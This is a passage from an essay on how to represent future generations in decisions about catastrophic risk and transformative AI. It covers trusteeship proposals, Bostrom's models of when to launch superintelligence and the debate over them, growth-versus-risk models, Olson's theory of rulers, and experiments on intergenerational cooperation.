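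But we can fairly safely assume that future people will need clean air, water and food, and will not want chronic disease. Zwarthoed adds that we can partly predict the values of the next generation or two, because we will educate them. This is true, but it is an awkward defence of representation, because the more the living shape their successors' values, the less the successors' agreement shows that they were represented well. MacAskill gives the example of a dictator who designs the next generation to approve of the regime.

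Future people will also disagree with each other. Even a representative who knew exactly what they wanted would have to decide whose wishes to follow. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note that each generation may want the burdens to fall on a different generation. So a representative can say with some confidence that poison and famine would harm future people, but still has little basis for siding with one later generation over another.

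### Their numbers would swamp the living

John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If proxies cast an equal vote for each future person, then even at a thousand to one, the living would hold only about 0.1% of the votes. The proxies could then take nearly everything the living have by a valid majority vote.

Two proposals limit the power of future people's representatives. Kristian Ekeli's plan, as Zwarthoed describes it, would reserve about 5% of seats for them and let a large enough majority of them delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. John and MacAskill envisage two houses that could each block the other. Arrangements like these protect the living well enough, but Thompson objects that the quotas are arbitrary, since no principle of equal representation produces 5%.

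The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which is hard to apply to future people because of their numbers. Anyone who accepts that they should have a say, but not in proportion to their numbers, must be relying on some other principle as well. The analogy with guardians avoids this difficulty better, because a guardian argues a child's case before a judge and does not need a majority on the bench. This suggests giving representatives of the future the power to raise questions, demand answers and delay decisions, while leaving the final vote to people who must stand for election.

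### Anyone can claim to speak for them

People not yet born cannot correct those who claim to speak for them. Two AI developers could both appeal to the people of 2150 without either of them lying, one arguing that every year of delay denies those people cures and wealth, and the other that haste might deny them existence. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, notes that people have made claims on behalf of future generations for aims ranging from a liveable environment to the restoration of an empire. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey warn that representatives may use the unborn as cover for their own agenda.

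Legislators could try to limit who may make such claims. Andrew Dobson suggested letting people with a strong commitment to environmental sustainability elect the future's representatives. But environmentalists are only one of the groups that care about posterity, and they do not represent its other interests, such as sound public finances. Ekeli would give every citizen a second vote for special parties devoted to the future, and would have the highest courts decide which parties qualify. Judges would then have to rule on who truly cares about posterity, which seems likely to draw courts into party politics.

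Normally, a claim to represent a group succeeds only if the group accepts it. Because future people cannot do this, Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, propose a hypothetical acceptance criterion, under which a representative is legitimate if we can reasonably expect that future people would approve of how that person represents them. They compare this with a relative who makes a medical decision for an unconscious patient and must base it on what the patient would have agreed to.

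Since anybody could claim to pass this test, Byskov and Hyams derive two requirements that are easier to check:

- Representatives should have lived through something like what future people will face, because expert advisers can supply data but not a sense of what it is like.
- Representatives should have a strong motive to help. Candidates can fake this, so Byskov and Hyams rely on psychological research which finds that similar experiences often produce empathy, and that empathy leads people to help.

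Byskov and Hyams conclude that people already suffering from climate change should speak for future generations on climate policy. One objection is that these people need help now and might favour relief paid for with debt. Byskov and Hyams answer that many policies, such as reducing inequality, would help both groups, and that empathy would restrain present sufferers where the groups' interests conflict. This answer is rather optimistic, especially where money is short. They also quote Ronald Dworkin's older objection to hypothetical agreement, that if an arrangement is fair, saying people would have agreed to it adds nothing. They leave this objection open because the two requirements would be useful either way.

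The criterion is harder to apply to AI. We can learn something about flooded villages in 2100 from villages that flood today, but nobody has lived in a society that transformative AI has remade. For lock-in, the closest match may be people who have lived under a regime they could not remove, since they would at least know what it is like to inherit political arrangements made by others. No group has experienced anything comparable to human extinction.

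### Guardians may entrench the values of today

In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated that a generation's authority lasts about nineteen years, and argued that its laws and constitutions should expire with it. On this view, an official guardian of the future is another way for the dead to rule. The guardian would hold today's idea of a good life and, with a veto, could impose it on later generations who no longer shared it.

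However, Jefferson's principle that no generation may bind the next also limits what the living may do. A government that gave an AI system permanent power would violate it far more seriously than one that passed a law without an expiry date, so a guardian who tried to stop the handover would be defending the principle.

Thompson builds his proposal around this kind of guardian. The living would act as trustees of the democratic process rather than of later people's welfare in general. In the less demanding version, each generation must leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as it has. He models this on John Locke's rule that people may take land as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In the more demanding version, each generation must give later ones as much control as it can without reducing its own. Thompson does not choose between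 them, though he worries that the second may be too demanding.

His trustees could be a commission or a citizens' assembly. He leans towards the assembly because ordinary citizens today probably resemble ordinary citizens of the future more than experts do. The trustees could challenge and temporarily halt an act of government that would seriously damage later citizens' ability to govern themselves, subject to review by an independent court. They could also require governments to justify such damage and to report each year on whether citizens had gained or lost control. From time to time, they could recommend a constitutional convention so that citizens could free themselves from rules made by earlier generations.

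Trusteeship deals with several of the objections. The trustees do not need to know who will be alive in 2150 or what they will want, and a narrow mandate leaves trustees less room to pursue causes of their own. Trusteeship is also well suited to the problem of lock-in. Under Thompson's scheme, trustees would have clear grounds to challenge a plan to put police and soldiers under an AI system that no later parliament could switch off.

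The trustees' mandate excludes many harms to future people. If a government ruined the climate but left the electoral system intact, the trustees would have little basis to object unless the damage also undermined elections. Thompson assumes that there will be future citizens, so his principle does not directly explain why extinction would be bad. He also assumes that the country is a democracy. Under a rule of "as much as we have", a state that gives its citizens no control over the government does not owe their descendants any control either.

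### Misrepresentation and neglect

Setälä thinks the representation of future generations will probably remain inadequate however carefully it is designed, for two reasons. The first is misrepresentation, a failure of judgement in which people get future interests wrong through ignorance, bias or opportunism. The second is negligence, a failure of motivation in which nobody raises the future, officials do not try to learn about it, or they understand what is at stake but give way to an interest group or a majority of voters.

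Misrepresentation and negligence need different remedies. Careful discussion among a varied group of citizens, with access to experts, can correct a good deal of misrepresentation, because participants have to defend their claims and listen to others. Setälä is less confident that discussion corrects negligence. If a proposal would disadvantage nearly everyone in the room, they may all agree to play down the future, and nobody from the future is there to object. Over several meetings, participants may also become friends and reinforce each other's bias.

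One proposal is to add participants who play the role of future people, which researchers have tried in experiments. These participants can demand reasons for decisions, which adds some accountability. But they pay the same taxes as everyone else alive today, so they still have a personal stake in present policy.

Her distinction shows why many of the replies above are only partly convincing. Trusteeship and hypothetical acceptance mainly address misrepresentation, by limiting what a representative may say or improving how representatives are chosen, but neither gives a finance minister much reason to listen. John's delayed pensions are meant to motivate, but they would pay only the members of the assembly. In AI policy, negligence may well be the larger problem, because a minister can fully understand the danger of lock-in and still fear falling behind a rival country.

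### What living people would pay for

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley try to avoid the problem of motivation by appealing to people who already vote. They argue that the interests of the living are enough to justify far more spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

They consider a ten-year programme for the United States that includes better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They judge that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then runs as follows:

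1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
2. US agencies put a value on a saved life by looking at what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At $7 million, the lowest figure used by the Department of Transportation, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
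3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, which makes their share about $517 billion.

So the programme is worth its cost even if only living Americans count. This result depends heavily on the assumed reduction of 0.1 points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On these cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans fall below the cost if the true reduction is less than about 0.08 points. But Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is a better estimate, and they chose low values for their other assumptions. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the total benefits are more than twenty times the cost. The case for spending much more than governments do now looks solid.

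Shulman and Thornley also argue that a democracy should not go further on longtermist grounds alone. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice by the living is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Governments might have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would throw out a government that tried this. A policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis could survive elections, and they think it would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much.

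This is a good argument against giving future people overwhelming weight, but a weaker one against giving them any weight at all. A person can think it would be especially terrible for their own generation to end human history, and accept higher taxes to prevent it, without agreeing to live underground. A representative with a power of delay would not force anyone to do so either. Shulman and Thornley themselves say that governments should also fund, as far as citizens are willing to pay, what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for the living but improve humanity's prospects. Their main example is refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

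Their approach covers lock-in poorly because it is based on lives saved, and a regime that used AI to make itself permanent might kill very few people. It could even keep the present generation comfortable while denying its descendants any way out. Most of the loss would fall after 2100, when a discount rate of 7% reduces it to less than a hundredth of its value. Living people would pay something out of affection to avoid leaving their grandchildren in such a world, but their affection is weaker for more distant descendants.

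People alive today may also want AI to be developed faster than later generations would choose. One drawback of very cautious regulation, according to Shulman and Thornley, is that people alive today might miss technologies that would improve and extend their lives. A seventy-year-old with a failing heart could reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for an early cure. People born in 2100 would get the cure either way if the world survived, so they would have good reason to want the patient to wait.

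## Models of who gains from haste and who gains from waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses a heart patient as the main example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper on when to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease, who can live with a small daily risk that adds up or accept a much larger risk once, in surgery, for the chance of many healthy years. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while people who decline to build superintelligence will still die, as about 170,000 do every day.

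Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal view for later work. His models therefore describe what people alive today would want if they cared only about the length and quality of existing lives.

### The break-even risk

Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%. At that rate people could expect to live another 1,400 years or so. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

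(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The same calculation works for any age. The table uses round numbers for the years people are assumed to have left. It also covers a more modest case that Bostrom considers, in which success adds only 20 years to a life.

| Age | Assumed years left | Break-even risk if success means 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
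|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 95.7% | 25% |
| 40 | 40 | 97.1% | 33% |
| 60 | 20 | 98.6% | 50% |
| 80 | 8 | 99.4% | 71% |

Age hardly affects how much risk a person could accept if success means 1,400 years of life, because that far exceeds the time anyone has left. If success adds 20 years, an 80-year-old could accept nearly three times the risk that a 20-year-old could. The 97% figure for acceptable risk results mostly from assuming a very large gain in lifespan.

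*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, well below even the lowest figure in the table. Anyone who would refuse a 10% risk must therefore doubt the expected benefits, expect the risk to fall if we wait, or care about something besides the life expectancy of people alive today.

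### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model deals with waiting. People face a constant yearly risk of death, *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, until the launch, and a much lower one, *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, if it succeeds. The risk of disaster starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. If the launch comes after *t* years, expected remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

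The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But one person in 40 dies during that year and loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance of such a life by about two points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, while deaths that year lower the average person's chance of a very long life by little more than one. The best wait is then over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%.

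Long waits make sense only when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If a 50% risk halves every year, a four-year wait is enough. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it so little that people alive today do best if AI is launched immediately.

Age matters much more here than in the break-even calculation. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years, someone with 20 years left would want to wait about four, and someone with eight years left would want to launch immediately. The formula crudely assumes that each person's yearly risk of death is constant, whereas a 20-year-old's risk is low now and rises later. Interests in timing therefore differ even among people alive today, leaving aside the unborn.

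Discounting usually lengthens the wait, which may seem odd, since discounting is often a sign of short-termism. The reason is that the reward for success lies mostly in distant centuries, which a discount rate shrinks, while the risk of dying in a failed launch is close. Take the 50% risk that falls by 1% a year:

- With no discounting, the best course is to launch at once.
- With a pure time preference of 3% a year, it is to wait 29 years.
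- If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is to launch at once again, because impatience now makes people want the better life sooner.
- If people also value each extra year somewhat less the more years they already have, it is to wait a little over four years.

The facts about AI are the same in all four cases. Only people's preferences differ, and the answer still moves by decades.

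Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, a system capable enough to launch arrives in five years. The risk falls slowly until then, fast for the next few months, less fast for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause after the system arrives is about nine months, and if it is 50%, about 16 months. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop a capable system quickly and then take more time before launching it.

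### Priority for the worst off

Many people think public policy should give extra weight to those who are badly off. Bostrom argues that doing so favors an even shorter wait before launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them cannot wait for the odds of success to improve.

Bostrom disagrees with the argument that the young have a stronger claim because someone who has lived seventy years has had a full life. That argument would make the best wait much longer, but he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value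 their lives, but weaker evidence about whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives.

The implications of giving priority to the worst off also depend on who is counted. The worst-off people in history might be those born under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, but a person-affecting view does not count them because they do not exist yet.

### Bostrom's calculation of 2003

In 2003 Bostrom worked out the value of delay from the impersonal view. If humanity one day settles the stars, he calculated, each second of delay costs at least ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a sliver of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percentage point of a billion years is ten million years. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single point would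 be worth a delay of more than ten million years. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.)

In the 2026 model, with a 10% risk of disaster, cutting that risk by one percentage point gives each person about 14 more years of expected life, and a year's delay takes away about 30. A one-point cut is therefore worth a delay of between five and six months, which is shorter than the earlier figure by a factor of around twenty million.

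Bostrom did not need to change his mind about ethics between the two calculations. He had already noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people must survive long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper works out that remark in detail. Nearly all of the difference between the calculations comes from whose interests they count, and no engineer or safety test can settle that choice.

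How long it is worth waiting also depends on the size of the risk, which is disputed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from that argument and proposes a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades. A person-affecting view can also support a wait that long if the danger is great enough. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 31 years. With a 10% risk, it gives an immediate launch if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and a wait of about 19 months if the risk halves each year. At that lower level of risk, the case for waiting decades has to rest largely on the interests of people who are not yet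 alive, or on what living people want for them.

### What the living want for those who come after

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive today, and mostly their wellbeing, when many of them also care about future generations. Haggstrom has written for years about the dangers of advanced technology and counts Bostrom among his main influences. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would not say even 1% and would find the question absurd.

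Bostrom does discuss concern for others. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He suggests that the two roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for relatives who are all alive, but it fails for descendants born in 2100, because people today can care about them while they don't yet exist to care about people today.

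Others raised similar objections in the online debate about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. He compared leaving these wishes out to deciding on an operation without asking what the patient wants. Oliver Habryka argued that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

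Bostrom answered that he treats the person-affecting view as one voice in what he calls a moral parliament, without defending it as correct, and thinks it worth finding out what it implies. He thinks the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. On who should decide, he replied that patients can make their own choice and still want someone to set out the trade-offs.

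Bostrom and Habryka also disagreed about what governments care about. Habryka said that governments consider effects decades ahead in climate policy and centuries ahead in rules for nuclear waste. He was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens and leave large debts to later ones, so "benefit currently existing citizens" describes their behaviour better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

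Bostrom and Habryka are each partly right. Governments don't treat all possible people equally, but Habryka claimed only that hardly anyone is indifferent to extinction, and Bostrom's point about debt does not answer that claim.

One reader re-ran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations, and the best waits became much longer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people do best to wait eight months, and they can expect to live another 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be down to about 6%, and they would still expect to live another 1,008 years. The same assumption turned every immediate launch in Bostrom's basic timing model into a delay of at least four years.

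Probably the most useful result in the debate is that the case for haste holds only if people care almost nothing about what happens after they die. People who care modestly, as most seem to, would in many cases wait a decade or so, but nowhere near the ten million years that the impersonal calculation would justify.

### What the model leaves out

Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk of disaster can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years would score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the first option monstrous, and the second is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

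Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable". It shows only that, on the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, and it leaves out fairness, among other things. The paper says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

Haggstrom calls such statements a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while still spreading it. He worries in particular that the recommendation will encourage the heads of AI companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. This is harsh on Bostrom, who says plainly what he has left out. But in his conclusion he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only if future people do not count. An executive or minister could easily remember the analogy without that condition.

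Haggstrom would require consent for a launch. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes a solid majority of the world's population instead. Majority consent would be a far better basis for a launch than one company's decision. But only living people could give it, and they stand to get the cure. People born in 2100 would have to rely on whatever concern the majority felt for them.

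The model has two other gaps. First, its only outcomes are a very long life or death, so it would count a permanent dictatorship as a success if the subjects lived long enough. (Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which is also based on lives saved, has the same weakness.) Second, it mostly assumes that nothing except superintelligence will greatly extend life. Bostrom agrees that good anti-ageing medicine would change the answer. If ageing slowed by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would age people less than a ten-year wait does now. Anyone who wants the living to be more patient therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing, though nobody knows how soon it would succeed.

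Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong is more practical. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. A temporary pause might become permanent, or the machinery that enforces it might push the world towards totalitarian rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposed treaty would create some paths to authoritarian rule, but says the current course is riskier. So people who represent later generations cannot simply ask for delay, because a badly enforced delay could cause the lock-in they fear.

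Turnover among decision-makers is another reason a pause might never end. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would usually prevent this, but a single world body might have no competitors.

### Jones's model of growth and existential risk

Bostrom's patients gamble for longer lives, while the gamble in the economist Charles Jones's 2024 model is for wealth. In that model, a utilitarian planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction.

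In a simple version of the reasoning, the planner should keep the AI running as long as

*g* > δ × *v*

Here *g* is the growth that the AI adds each year, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. (In the Green Book's formula, δ is pure time preference instead.) As people get richer, an extra pound matters less to them but being alive matters just as much, so *v* rises and eventually the growth is no longer worth the risk.

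Suppose the AI adds 10% a year to growth and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner should then stop when *v* reaches 10. If it starts at 6, the date depends on how quickly money loses its value:

- If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Income rises about 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three.
- If every doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years. Income rises by a little over half, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

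Small differences in the assumption about how people value money determine whether a planner accepts a risk of one in three or one in 25. Nobody knows which assumption is right for people 50 times richer than we are, since no society has ever been that rich.

According to Bostrom's summary, Jones also found that the planner will tolerate a much larger total risk if AI lowers death rates as well. A rich person gains little from another million pounds, but another healthy year keeps about its full value. So someone too comfortable to risk death for money may still risk it for a longer life. If AI could double a person's remaining years from 40 to 80, the gain in life expectancy alone would justify a risk of death of up to 50%, however rich the person was.

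However, this reasoning works much better for people alive now than for humanity over time. If the population stays the same size, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived hardly changes. From an impersonal view, the main gain to weigh against the risk of extinction is then the higher quality of those years. Longer lives justify a large risk mainly if they make the population bigger or if it matters that the same people go on living.

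Haste does not always conflict with the interests of future people, though. Bostrom describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself and too little wealth to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve humanity's chances in the long run, even if it raised the risk for a while. The argument depends on rich societies spending heavily on safety, and it is weaker if the growth comes from the same technology as the danger.

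People may also respond badly to the danger itself. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) separates two reasons for impatience, the chance that you will die and the chance that everyone will. Having children partly hedges against your own death, because they can enjoy what you leave them, but it does not hedge against extinction. A person who believes extinction is likely therefore has more reason to spend now and less reason to invest in anything that pays off later, including prevention. If this is right, campaigners who convince the public that extinction is near could make people less willing to pay for safety, at least those who think their contribution will make little difference.

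### Olson and the secure ruler

In all these models, somebody chooses on everyone's behalf. Real rulers choose partly for themselves, and the economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1990s why some still show restraint. A roving bandit takes everything he can find and moves on. A bandit who settles and controls a territory does better by taking only part of what people produce, so that they have a reason to produce more next year. He may even pay for roads and keep other bandits out, because he gets a share of the extra income.

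The restraint depends on how long he expects to stay in power. A ruler might have a choice between collecting 30 a year in tax for as long as he rules and seizing 150 now, which would ruin the economy. If his chance of losing power is 5% a year, he will collect 600 in tax on average, so he leaves people's property alone. At 20% a year the same ruler will collect only 150 on average, and above that he does better to seize everything.

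Olson saw that even a secure king will die, so his subjects have reason to hope for a long reign and an undisputed heir. Democracies, by contrast, restrain themselves because the governing majority also earns its living in the economy and so loses more from ruinous taxes than a king would.

Applied to AI, the argument gives a secure ruler a reason for caution, because he already has a great deal and a system that escaped his control could take all of it. But Olson's ruler is patient because his future is secure, and force cannot protect him from aging. Bostrom's arithmetic gives an old ruler a reason for haste. A dictator of 75 may be sure of keeping power until he dies but have only ten years to enjoy it. If superintelligence might give him centuries, his personal break-even risk is over 99%, and nobody can vote him out for taking that risk.

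### Do one-party states look further ahead?

Rulers plan further ahead when their hold on power is secure, and many autocrats have very little security. Olson's argument therefore supports only part of the claim, often made by admirers of one-party states, that these states can plan for decades because they don't face elections. A dictator who loses power may go to prison or be shot, while a prime minister who loses an election goes home, and the party may be back in five years. An autocrat who fears a coup therefore has a shorter time horizon than most elected politicians, and more reason to grab whatever will help him this year.

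A ruling party is a better candidate than a single ruler to represent long-term interests, since it can outlast its leaders. It can have a lasting stake in at least its own rule. But this works only while the party is stronger than its leader. When China removed its limit on presidential terms in 2018, an orderly handover became less certain and the country's plans became more closely tied to Xi Jinping's lifetime.

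China's record also shows that a government can plan far ahead and still plan badly. The one-child policy, which began around 1980, was an attempt to shape the population for generations. The government kept to it for some 35 years and ended up with an ageing population and too few births. In the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the government asked people to make sacrifices for future abundance, and tens of millions died in the famine that followed. A free press and competitive elections would probably have forced a change of course sooner in both cases. Thompson had this protection in mind when he defended democracy's bias towards the present.

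Elected governments can sometimes keep to a long plan as well. Norway has saved much of its oil income in a fund since the 1990s, under governments of different parties. Each party could save without being sure of staying in office, because enough voters and politicians on both sides wanted the fund to continue.

A few cases like these cannot settle the matter, and people who make the comparison tend to remember the autocracies that lasted and built railways while forgetting the many that collapsed within a few years. The general claim that one-party states look further ahead is probably false. It is more plausible that a secure ruling party can carry out a long project without interruption, whether or not the project is good.

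With transformative AI, that kind of security could either help or harm long-term interests. A party that expects to govern in 2100 has a strong reason to avoid building AI that might escape its control. It has an equally strong reason to want AI that would keep it in power, and the people who would live under it in 2100 have no say in the choice. A party that is secure at home may also still face threats from abroad. If it believes that a rival country will soon have AI that gives it a decisive advantage, it may plan only as far ahead as the end of the race, much as a democracy would.

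## Experiments in which people decide for their successors

Models such as Bostrom's and Jones's rely on assumptions about how much the living care about those who come after them. An experimenter can instead give people some money and see whether they use it up or leave some for the next group. The next group cannot reward or punish them, so nobody has a selfish reason to leave anything.

### The intergenerational goods game

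Hauser, Rand and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the intergenerational goods game, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five players make up a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for five new players. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow. The players, Americans who did small jobs online, earned 50 cents for taking part and could make up to a dollar more.

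When players chose freely, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units, but the pools collapsed anyway. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool in that generation, two in the third, and none in the fourth. One player who takes 20 units can push a group over the limit even if the other four take only ten each. If 68% of players take no more than their share, only about 15% of five-player groups will have no one who takes more.

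Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and all of them received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

Standard economic theory does not predict this result. In most games about shared resources, selfish players vote for restraint because it benefits their own group, but here restraint benefits only strangers, so a selfish player should vote to take 20. The vote worked because most players were not selfish. It let three moderate players overrule two greedy ones. With 68% of players moderate, about 81% of groups have a moderate majority. The vote also reassured players who will sacrifice only if others do. The share of moderate choices rose to 88%, which gives nearly 99% of groups a moderate majority.

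Both effects depend on the vote binding every player. In another version, three players followed a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate thousands of longer games. After 15 generations, 84% of pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players. The researchers compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

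Where no authority can bind everyone, players may still be able to punish each other. In a laboratory version with groups of three, players could pay to fine members of their own generation. As a result, the share of later generations that inherited anything rose from 14% to 33%, but most still inherited nothing.

Voting also became less reliable when restraint required more sacrifice. In the experiments by Hauser and colleagues, each cut of ten percentage points in the share of the pool that people could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 points. A median vote binds everyone to the middle voter's choice, so if most voters believed that early superintelligence would save their lives, a binding vote could commit everyone to rushing its development.

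### Distrust within a generation

A group can empty the pool because its members don't care about their successors, or because they don't trust each other. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues separated these explanations in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (2026). Their pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took 30 or fewer. Each generation's decision was made either by one person or by three people choosing at the same time without talking.

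Of those who decided alone, 98% left enough for the pool to refill in the first generation, and 96% did so in later ones. In groups of three, 70% took no more than their share in the first generation, and 76% did so in later ones. If each person has a 70% chance of holding back, all three will do so only about a third of the time. Bayle and colleagues estimate that the pool would last 4.7 of the five generations with lone deciders and 1.7 with groups of three. The second figure is somewhat too low, because some players took much less than their share, which offset those who took more.

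In the model that Bayle and colleagues use to explain this, a player in a group of three holds back when

β × *p* ≥ (20 − *z*)/(50 − *z*)

Here β is how much the player cares about later generations, *p* is how likely the player thinks the others are to cooperate, and *z* is the most the player can take without emptying the pool. When *z* is ten, the right-hand side is a quarter. A player with a β of 0.4 will then hold back if *p* is 70%, but will take all 20 units if *p* is 50%. The player cares equally about the future in both cases but trusts the others less in the second.

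The lone players' choices are weak evidence that one powerful decision-maker would look after the future better than several rivals. These players were ordinary people who made only a few choices, had no opponents to fear, and could not use the pool to keep themselves in charge.

### Future Design

Voting and trust both draw on concern that people already have. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo wanted to strengthen that concern. He recalls in *Future Design* (2019) that he proposed a "Ministry of the Future", in which living people would negotiate with everyone else on behalf of an imaginary future generation. A colleague then told him that the Iroquois had long considered such decisions from the standpoint of the seventh generation after them.

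Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues ran an experiment with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. Each generation was a group of three students, who had ten minutes to choose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700 yen. If they chose the larger sum, both of the next group's options shrank by 900 yen. In some groups, one student had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that student was still paid from the present group's money.

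Of the groups with such a student, 60% (21 of 35) chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% (7 of 25) of the groups without one. The student also won over other members of the group, 54% of whom favoured the sustainable option by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% of members in groups that had no spokesman.

This is a large effect from a simple change, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 60 groups belonged to only 12 chains, and each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so their decisions were not independent. Students instructed by a professor may also follow an assigned role more closely than other people would. The students could also see their successors in the waiting room, whereas nobody today can see people who will be born in 2150.

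Later tests have given mixed results. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* tested a method without a spokesman, in which each player made a request as a member of the next generation before deciding as a member of the present one. This made players about 16% more likely to choose the sustainable option. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (2026), Kuo, Wu and colleagues review this research and report that imaginary future people had a clear effect in rural Bangladesh but little in the country's cities. In another experiment, imaginary future people did not make participants more willing to donate to environmental groups.

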